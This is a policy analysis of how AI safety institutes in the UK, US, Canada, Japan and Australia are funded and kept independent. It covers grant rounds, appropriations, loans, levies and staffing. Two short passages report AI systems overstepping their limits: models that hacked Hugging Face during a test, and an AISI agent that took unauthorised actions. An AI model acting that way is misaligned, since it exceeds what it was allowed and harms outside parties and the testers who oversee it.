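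The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and announced grants to 60 projects in February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government, had added £12 million by then. This brought the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project, with individual grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million.

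The public announcements include amounts for only some of the contributions. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), or 21% of the total. Canada promised up to C$1 million (around £540,000), or 2%. The other £21 million or so came from AISI and the remaining partners, and may include some of the £5 million in cloud computing that Amazon offered. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of the fund is British public money.

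The £27 million is the sum of what the partners were willing to give, and doesn't seem to be based on an estimate of how much alignment research the world needs. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's grant as paying for more projects that reviewers had already approved, without giving it any influence over the selection. At the average grant size, its £5.6 million pays for about 12 of the 60 projects. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more. Some of them presumably deserved to be rejected, but the shortlist is still a better guide to how much funding the field could absorb than any share of GDP.

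CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that manages Canada's contribution, reserved the money for Canadian research. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four projects, each of which receives C$165,000 for a year and possibly a second. One is on measuring failures so rare that ordinary tests never catch them, which could eventually make the 300-attempt tests described earlier cheaper for every government. The first year costs C$660,000, so the rest of the C$1 million would fund a second year for only two projects. Reserving money for national researchers makes a contribution easier to defend at home, and other countries can still read the findings, but the money can't go to a better proposal from elsewhere.

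A fund built from voluntary gifts also has no guaranteed minimum. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised that applications for a second round would open that summer. The project's website, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had moved into the field hoping for a second grant would have had to find other funding.

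### What the smaller institutes do

Three of the smaller countries publish enough to compare what they spend.

| Country | Money | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | A small office, with researchers elsewhere | Research grants, synthetic content |
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion in the 2025 supplementary budget | 31, some part-time (April 2026) | Guides for companies, tests in Japanese, robots |
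| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | Four teams | Advice to regulators, monitoring, some testing |

Canada gets most of its capacity by funding people employed by other organizations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes an office inside the ministry that handles policy and international work. CIFAR runs the grants, and the National Research Council, a government laboratory, had started 13 projects on subjects such as detecting deepfakes. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the grants came to C$2.4 million in 2025. This arrangement avoids much of the hiring problem, but a professor with a one-year grant can't set aside all other work to test a new model before its release.

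*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Japanese Cabinet Office plan for strengthening the country's AI safety institute, says the institute has been unable to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. The institute published the work of national laboratories and contractors under its own name, did not look for backdoors, and produced only guides for companies. The plan attributes these shortcomings to a lack of people and money.

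The institute's funding has since grown faster than its staff. It received ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion in the next one, 23 times as much. The larger sum is £44 million at the plan's exchange rate, though part of it will pay another laboratory to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. The prime minister has asked for a body of 200 people, like Britain's, and the plan's timetable is for 60 in fiscal year 2026 and 100 by 2028. To get there quickly, ministries are lending officials for a year or two, but most of the 13 posts involve administration, guidelines and liaison. Japan has no guaranteed minimum budget to support its staff target, because a supplementary budget is a one-off and the Cabinet Office was still considering how to provide stable funding.

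Australia has the opposite arrangement, a modest A$7.9 million that continues indefinitely. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal papers released on request, describes the institute as a branch of the department with no legal powers. One of its four teams evaluates models. At the American cost per post used earlier, the funding would pay for about a dozen people, or three per team if divided equally. Australian salaries are lower, so the actual headcount may be closer to twice that.

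*AI on a budget* (Dudley-Nicholson) reports from a Senate hearing that Australia's AI Safety Institute had A$3.5 million for its first year. That leaves nearly A$8.8 million a year for the next three years, and the permanent budget after that will be about 10% lower. A senator at the hearing compared the institute unfavourably with Britain's and Canada's, and the minister replied that it would get stronger over time. Chaney (2026), a member of parliament, proposes A$100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* and compares that with a federal budget of A$735 billion. Like the F-35 comparison for CAISI, this shows only that the country could afford it.

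Singapore's institute is based in a university, South Korea's is in a government research laboratory, and France's combines several existing agencies, so their costs are harder to separate from those of the organisations involved. Singapore has been more useful than its size would suggest because it specialises in testing finished applications and has helped lead every joint test. Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore with Canada and South Korea as countries that work through open-source tools and their research communities, whereas Britain and the United States build testing capacity inside government. India announced an institute in 2025 that works through universities and other partners. Because India is outside the network, it can read the published guides but does not take part when members choose the next joint test.

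### What sharing saves and what it risks

Governments could save the most by sharing the work of building tests. The Institute for Progress estimated CAISI's staff cost for this work at $24.6 million a year. At that rate, ten governments building tests separately would spend $246 million a year. If one government built the tests and the other nine each spent a tenth as much on checking and adapting them, the total would be about $47 million a year.

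Most of that saving isn't real, because small countries would never have spent $24.6 million. Even a one-tenth share, nearly $2.5 million, is about half of Australia's permanent budget. The actual benefit of sharing for a small country is getting tests it would otherwise go without. But a country that relies on other people's work still needs a budget well above zero.

Free-riding is less of a problem when one country gains enough from testing to pay for it alone. If good tests are worth £40 million a year to Britain and cost £25 million, Britain will build them whether or not anyone else pays. If they are worth only £20 million to Britain and £10 million to each of nine other countries, no country would pay for them alone, although they would be worth £110 million to the ten together. If the nine paid £1 million each, Britain's share would fall to £16 million and every country would gain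 more than it paid. The network has no way to collect such payments. Partners have paid into the Alignment Project, a British-run fund, but for research grants and not yet for testing.

Secrecy limits sharing most in evaluations of the most serious risks. In its contribution to the network's open questions, Canada's institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive details, such as test data on weapons and hacking, or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing such details could help attackers and spoil the test.

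Sharing such material privately brings back the weakest-link problem, because one careless government can leak a secret that all the others have protected. If ten governments hold a test and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the chance of a leak somewhere is nearly 10%. If one of them has a 10% chance instead, the total rises to about 18%. A government with secret tests will therefore prefer to share them with a few partners it trusts. Australia and Britain signed such an agreement in May 2026. It includes sharing information about new risks and the best ways to test for them, according to the *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Japan plans to use security clearances for its institute, which should make it easier for other governments to trust. Kenya may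 find it much harder to join this kind of arrangement than to join the network.

Governments also have unequal access to companies. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with Japan's institute in October 2025, but the main terms the Cabinet Office lists are exchanging information, developing tools and discussing trends, and none of them covers testing models before release. Canada has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Australia has several with frontier companies. A small institute can offer a company less expertise than AISI can in return for early access, and a company has good reason not to give an unreleased model to ten governments. Most countries will have to rely on whatever pre-release results AISI and CAISI are able and willing to share.

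In June 2026 the Trump administration curbed CAISI's publications, and in September it reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. These actions show how quickly the supply of shared evaluation results can stop. A country that used the British results as a backup for the American ones could have lost both through decisions by the same administration. The AI Office is a more independent second source because it can compel developers to cooperate, although EU law also obliges it to protect the trade secrets it learns.

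The cheapest safeguard is the ability to test models after their release, which needs no government's permission. Even a small institute can afford the computing for hour-long tasks. But on the high estimate given earlier, testing one model on week-long tasks would cost more than a tenth of what Australia will spend on its whole institute in a year.

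## How safety budgets are defended and cut

A country that borrows most of its tests from abroad still has to fund the rest itself, and that funding competes with everything else in its budget. CAISI had few open opponents in 2026. The White House and senior members of both parties on the House Science Committee asked Congress to give it more money. But in early December it was still operating on the same $10 million appropriation it had received in 2024.

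### Three years at $10 million

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Little of the 2024 money was new. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2026) points out that NIST could use up to $10 million a year on the new institute, but that Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% in 2024 and kept the cut in 2025.

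Several other figures were in play during 2026:

| Date | Who proposed or approved it | Yearly sum for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Congress | Up to $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 |
| April | White House | $27 million | Request for 2027 |
| May | House appropriators | Up to $15 million | Proposed appropriation for 2027 |
| Early June | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | $100 million | Authorisation in a draft bill |
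| 25 June | House Science Committee | $20 million | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 |
| 25 June | Jay Obernolte | $100 million | Amendment to H.R. 9363, withdrawn |

Only the January figure is money that CAISI has actually had.

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put the $100 million in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Congress would still have had to approve the money every year, so Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* (2026) was wrong to tell businesses that the draft would free CAISI from the uncertainty of annual appropriations. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed, and Transformer judged that this left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors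 then tried to pass parts of it separately.

One of those parts was H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The 16 June text would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, enough to fund about 44 posts at the Institute for Progress's rates. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal hiring and pay rules, with salaries capped at a level tied to the vice president's. The bill would expire five years after becoming law. If Congress passed it in early 2027, CAISI would lose its legal basis in early 2032, during the last year of authorised funding.

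On 25 June the House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, after adding to the minimum work the bill requires of CAISI. According to the committee's record, members added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the authorisation from $20 million to $100 million and lift the cap on experts, but withdrew both, and the authorisation stayed at $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans.

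According to Transformer, the House rule on the appropriators' ceiling kept members from formally introducing larger sums. But the committee's record shows that Obernolte introduced one, so the rule probably only prevented a vote on it. The chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill's later progress.

Obernolte called $20 million insufficient for the centre's responsibilities but acknowledged, according to Roll Call, that "it is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". Four weeks later he told a hearing that the eventual figure would be closer to $100 million. The task-based estimates support his point about uncertainty, but admitting it is awkward in a negotiation, because an appropriator who hears that nobody knows the right figure has little reason to go above the lowest one proposed.

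### From the July hearing to the December stopgap

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was the witness at that hearing on 22 July. He agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He wanted the centre to attract skilled people from industry for "tours of duty", which he said would cost money. He also told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

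*Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for the hearing, breaks down the increase the White House requested. About $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, and another $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. The administration sent Congress this request in April, but in June it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, even though the request included money for publishing them.

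The House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported its 2027 spending bill on 15 May, two months before Kratsios spoke. By Gates and Szakal's count, the bill would give NIST $1.3 billion, including $275 million for projects that lawmakers assign to others. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. That bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which lists AI among the fields the money would support but has no separate figure for CAISI. The White House asked for $854 million for NIST.

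A larger figure for CAISI in the final deal would still be a ceiling if it were preceded by "up to", as in 2026. Appropriators can set a minimum instead. The text of the Senate bill gives the International Trade Administration $590 million and requires it to spend "not less than" $16.4 million on enforcing trade duties against China. That minimum is larger than CAISI's whole appropriation.

Congress passed neither bill before the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law provides funding until 11 December, and the White House budget office has prepared for another lasting until 31 March, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The office asked for exceptions for programmes that it thinks can't stay at the old funding level. Akin's examples include moon missions, submarines and missile defence, but not AI testing.

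An extension to March would leave CAISI half a year to spend any increase. NIST had expected an average of nine months' work from each of its 34 new posts in the first year. If it started hiring in April and took just as long to fill them, it would get an average of three months' work from each. But the delay could also raise the final amount of funding, since Akin expects it to give the incoming Democratic majorities a chance to revise the spending bills.

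### National security and China

Supporters of testing most often argue from national security, and that argument has probably done the most to preserve CAISI under an administration that dislikes the word "safety". H.R. 9363 puts national security at the centre of the mandate, with evaluations of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The argument is sound within limits, since no company has a duty to defend a country.

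The security argument favours some kinds of safety work over others. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina proposed adding child safety assessments to the bill but had to withdraw the amendment. Long-term alignment research is also harder to present as defence against a named enemy. And if security is the only purpose, it is unclear why a standards agency should do the work. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's task of promoting growth could conflict with testing.

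Concern about security doesn't always lead to spending. In November, Senate appropriators worried that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks and so threaten the financial system. They told the Treasury to brief them within 180 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

Competition with China is a narrower version of the same argument, and it is popular with appropriators. The House Appropriations Committee lists its AI investments under the heading of countering China. The 2026 spending deal directs NIST to compare American and Chinese capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. In its own budget request, NIST promises to help the United States dominate foreign competitors.

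Competition with China is a good reason to test Chinese models for backdoors and measure how far behind they are. It is a weak reason to build a much larger centre, because many of these models have published weights and CAISI can test them without anyone's cooperation. The Institute for Progress included such tests even in its $26 million version. American companies can also use the aim of staying ahead of China to argue against testing their own models, by complaining that every week a new model spends with government testers is a week lost. Supporters of testing can reply that an insecure American model helps China too, but they are then arguing from national security again.

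### Confidence, fighter jets and recent incidents

Businesses that want to sell AI have their own reason to support public testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) argues that better measurement of AI's risks would build public trust and so encourage innovation. The software company Workday and a software trade association signed it alongside safety campaigners. The argument's main attraction is this broad coalition, which lets a legislator vote for testing without seeming to vote against the industry.

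There is less evidence that government testing leads businesses to buy more AI. The letter cites the wide use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, but this shows only that businesses find NIST's guidance useful. A better test would compare how quickly hospitals or banks adopt models with and without published government evaluations. Customers also need to be able to read the results, which they couldn't do once CAISI stopped publishing them.

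Relying too heavily on this argument is risky. Some tests will show that people should trust a model less, and a body that has promised its funders faster adoption will find such a result harder to report, even though it may be the most valuable thing the body learns that year.

Each congressional appropriations subcommittee gets a fixed allocation, and the one that funds NIST doesn't buy fighters. The equipped version of CAISI costs $84 million, about as much as an F-35. That comparison makes the sum sound trivial, but cancelling an F-35 would give NIST nothing unless Congress also moved part of the defence allocation.

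The $84 million competes mainly with other spending in the same bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* divides $81.1 billion among law enforcement, prisons, space, science, trade and the census. The committee says it had to add substantial money for the 2030 census because the Constitution requires one. The $84 million is about 0.1% of the bill's total but nearly 8% of the Senate's $1.1 billion for NIST, and NIST's managers would feel it as the larger share if NIST's total didn't rise. The small share of the bill is a better argument than the comparison with the jet, because the people who hear it could act on it.

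Incidents attract more attention than any of these arguments. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face during a test, and Obernolte used the case at a hearing the next day to show that CAISI's work was urgent. But the incident was poorly timed to influence the 2027 budget, because the House committee had settled its figure in May and the stopgap in October held spending near the old level.

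It is also unclear whether a larger testing budget would have prevented the hack. OpenAI had far more money than CAISI, and the fault lay in how OpenAI contained its own test. H.R. 9363 would not give CAISI the power to inspect a company's test environment. The incident is therefore at least as good an argument for mandatory reporting and inspection as for more evaluators. Supporters who cite incidents to justify funding also have to accept that some incidents reflect badly on testers. AISI's own agent took unauthorised actions in 2026, and a sceptical finance ministry could have treated that as a reason to pause AISI's growth.

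### Britain's extra £120 million

In the UK, by contrast, the chancellor, John Healey, gave AISI £120 million in the October 2026 Budget on top of the flat £60 million a year that the science department had planned. A few weeks earlier, AISI had explained how it had tightened its security. Since the department's plan, AISI had also tested Mythos Preview before its release and moved to the Cabinet Office. In September, the press had reported that the White House wanted American companies to withhold new models from AISI.

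Any of these could have helped AISI's case, but the public record doesn't show which of them persuaded the chancellor. The request from Washington could have helped or hurt it, because the request made a British source of expertise look more necessary but also raised the possibility that Britain would pay for testers who had nothing to test.

The Treasury announced the money as part of a wider plan for AI. What it is worth to AISI depends almost entirely on the unstated period that it covers:

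| If the money covers | Extra per year | AISI's yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Three years, 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years from 2026/27 | £30 million | £90 million |

The three-year and four-year totals are well above the £66 million for 2025/26. The one-year total would be nearly three times as much. To spend it, AISI would have to hire faster than it ever has, then shrink again. A settlement of £100 million a year would also pay for all the planned tests in the earlier example of rising test costs.

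AISI needed to convince far fewer people than CAISI did. A British chancellor with a majority in Parliament can add the money in one speech. In Washington, supporters need the White House, two appropriations committees and both chambers to agree on a number, and a separate committee to authorise it. But a British government can also withdraw a promise just as easily. When ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects in 2024, they could say that their predecessors had never allocated the money. AISI's managers should therefore check that the £120 million is in the Cabinet Office's published spending limits before they offer anyone a permanent job.

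### How each kind of protection ends

Supporters of a testing body can try to protect its funding in several ways. Only a new law could undo some of these protections, while others expire without anyone deciding to end them.

| Protection | What it secures | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Company credits | Computing on one company's machines | The company stops offering them |
| Gifts through a foundation | Grants, fellowships or equipment | Donors lose interest |
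| Loan | A fixed sum for a fixed period | It runs out, and the body has to repay it |
| Sum named in an explanatory statement | A year's money, sometimes only a maximum | Appropriators write something else next year |
| "Not less than" in an appropriations act | A minimum for that year | The act expires |
| Multi-year settlement | A figure to plan with | Ministers move the money |
| Statute establishing the body | Its existence and duties | Repeal, an expiry date or an empty appropriation |
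| Fees set by law | Income from companies each year | A new law, or companies avoiding a voluntary service |

These protections are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to undo, but a stronger protection doesn't always protect more money. H.R. 9363 would make it difficult for a president to abolish CAISI, but Congress could still appropriate just $1 million without breaking the law. Britain's aid law also stayed in force while ministers spent less than it required. A statute helps most with hiring, because candidates can see that the employer will still exist in three years. The five-year expiry date in H.R. 9363 weakens that benefit for anyone who joins near the end of the period.

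The 2026 appropriations act protects staff more directly. Agencies may not move funds in a way that cuts more than 5% of the employees or money supporting a programme unless Congress approves. In a centre of about 33 people, 5% is fewer than two posts. However, an agency can still shrink a team without formally cutting it by leaving posts empty when people resign.

CAISI's loan is the least secure part of its present funding. It came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which since May 2025 has given priority to projects that repay in full. The fund previously required repayment of at least half. If CAISI had to repay all $10 million over five years, it would owe $2 million a year, or a fifth of its present appropriation. The loan covers two years. Unless Congress fills the gap when it ends, CAISI's budget will fall by a third, from about $15 million to $10 million, without a vote to cut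 it.

The fund isn't secure either. Congress took back $100 million from it in 2024, and both chambers propose to add only $5 million in 2027. Lofgren's withdrawn amendment would have dealt with repayment, which matters for CAISI's next budget.

Gifts and cloud credits suit research better than testing. Amazon offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million of cloud computing, and a researcher who loses such credits can usually wait or find another supplier. A testing body may have only a week to examine a new model, which leaves little time to do either. If its computing comes from a cloud company that also develops or sells AI, the company could withdraw the offer when the test results start to hurt it. The testers would know this even if the company never did so.

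A foundation can partly separate donors from testers by pooling gifts from many sources and deciding for itself what to fund. But donors tend to prefer funding new projects to paying for salaries and security guards. A government might also respond to the gifts by reducing its own contribution. The conditions on American drug-review fees were written to prevent the same problem.

### Keeping the testers independent

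Public money can pay a testing body's salaries, but the body still depends on companies for access to their models. H.R. 9363 is meant to encourage companies to share information by promising confidentiality. CAISI would need a company's consent to publish information the company had given it, and no American government body could use that information to regulate the activity it describes. The director would also have to consult AI developers before publishing standards.

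These terms would probably give CAISI access to more models, but they would also let a company decide how much the public learns about an unfavourable result. The bill allows the director to publish evaluations, but readers may not learn much from one that omits everything the developer supplied. A fair compromise would let companies protect technical secrets but require CAISI always to publish which models it had tested, for which risks and with what overall conclusion.

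Governments can also interfere. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The ban on publishing assessments followed in June.

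More money would not have prevented any of this. H.R. 9363 would help a little, because the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and would take part in White House discussions of AI policy. But the bill's 16 June text sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on dismissal, so a commerce secretary who disliked a finding could replace the director.

Hiring from industry creates a less obvious conflict of interest. The tours of duty that Kratsios wants would bring in people who know how frontier models are built, but many of them would expect to return to the companies whose models they had tested. Governments can require them to sell their shares and bar them from working on their former employer's models. In a small team, though, the person barred may be the only one who understands the test.

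### Should industry pay?

Opponents of a larger public budget argue that AI companies should pay for the testing, as drug companies do, because they create the risk and earn the profits. The companies could afford it. If five large developers split the $84 million budget equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year, about 0.4% of what Anthropic reportedly spent on training models in 2025.

It is difficult to collect money from AI developers without letting them influence the testing it funds. A fee for each test would discourage companies from volunteering and give the tester a reason to keep its best customers happy. A levy on every developer above a certain size would avoid both problems, because a company would owe the same amount whether or not it cooperated. The government would collect the levy and set the testers' budget separately.

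The legislature could treat an industry levy as a replacement for public funding instead of an addition to it. Income from a few companies could also fall sharply if one of them failed or moved abroad. And a levy needs a law that grants the power to collect it, whereas H.R. 9363 expressly gives CAISI no regulatory or enforcement authority. It is reasonable for industry to pay, but in the United States that would require a stronger institution than the one Congress is considering.

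### The rest of the opponents' case

Opponents of a large CAISI can reasonably object that it would duplicate existing work. Companies already test their own models, and under H.R. 9363 the director must avoid repeating other work at NIST. Britain's AISI also tests companies' models. Transformer found that the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. An American taxpayer could fairly ask why Congress should spend $84 million to find what Britain already finds and has agreed to share.

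The documents don't prove that CAISI found nothing, since its results may be classified or confidential, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. CAISI also had only about a sixth of AISI's funding. Still, the objection rightly puts the burden of proof on CAISI's supporters. Before asking for a larger budget, they should be able to name the tests that neither a company nor an ally would run. The clearest examples are tests that use classified American data.

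Opponents can also point to how quickly the centre's mission grows. H.R. 9363 allows the director to take any other action needed for its broad aims. The larger draft bill would have gone further by having CAISI license and supervise the private organisations that audit frontier developers. Legislators who vote for a modest measurement centre may therefore end up funding something close to a regulator, with a correspondingly larger budget.

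The record supports the worry about growth, but it also shows that legislators are responsible for much of that growth. In June, members of Congress added three tasks in a single meeting, and House appropriators had already proposed that CAISI pay for grants on chip security. Refusing money won't stop legislators from adding tasks, and it leaves the same staff doing more things less well. Requiring a cost estimate for every new task would address the objection more directly.

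The hardest objection to answer is that a bigger CAISI might change nothing. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI's staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations counted for little. CAISI had just as little influence when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

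In the earlier illustration, officials acted on half of the warnings, and evaluation removed 5% of a risk. If they acted on only a tenth, the same tests would remove 1%. Getting officials to act on half of the warnings instead of a tenth would reduce the risk as much as making CAISI's tests five times as likely to find the danger, and it might cost very little. On this view, Congress should settle who has to listen to CAISI before it argues about a budget of $20 million or $100 million.

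Supporters can reply that influence partly depends on being good at the job. Officials in a crisis turn to whoever can give them a reliable answer by the next morning, and a centre with few staff and no permanent leader often can't. AISI has no power over companies either, yet it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI had both generous funding and close links to the prime minister's office from early on, so its success doesn't show whether CAISI needs more money or closer political links most.
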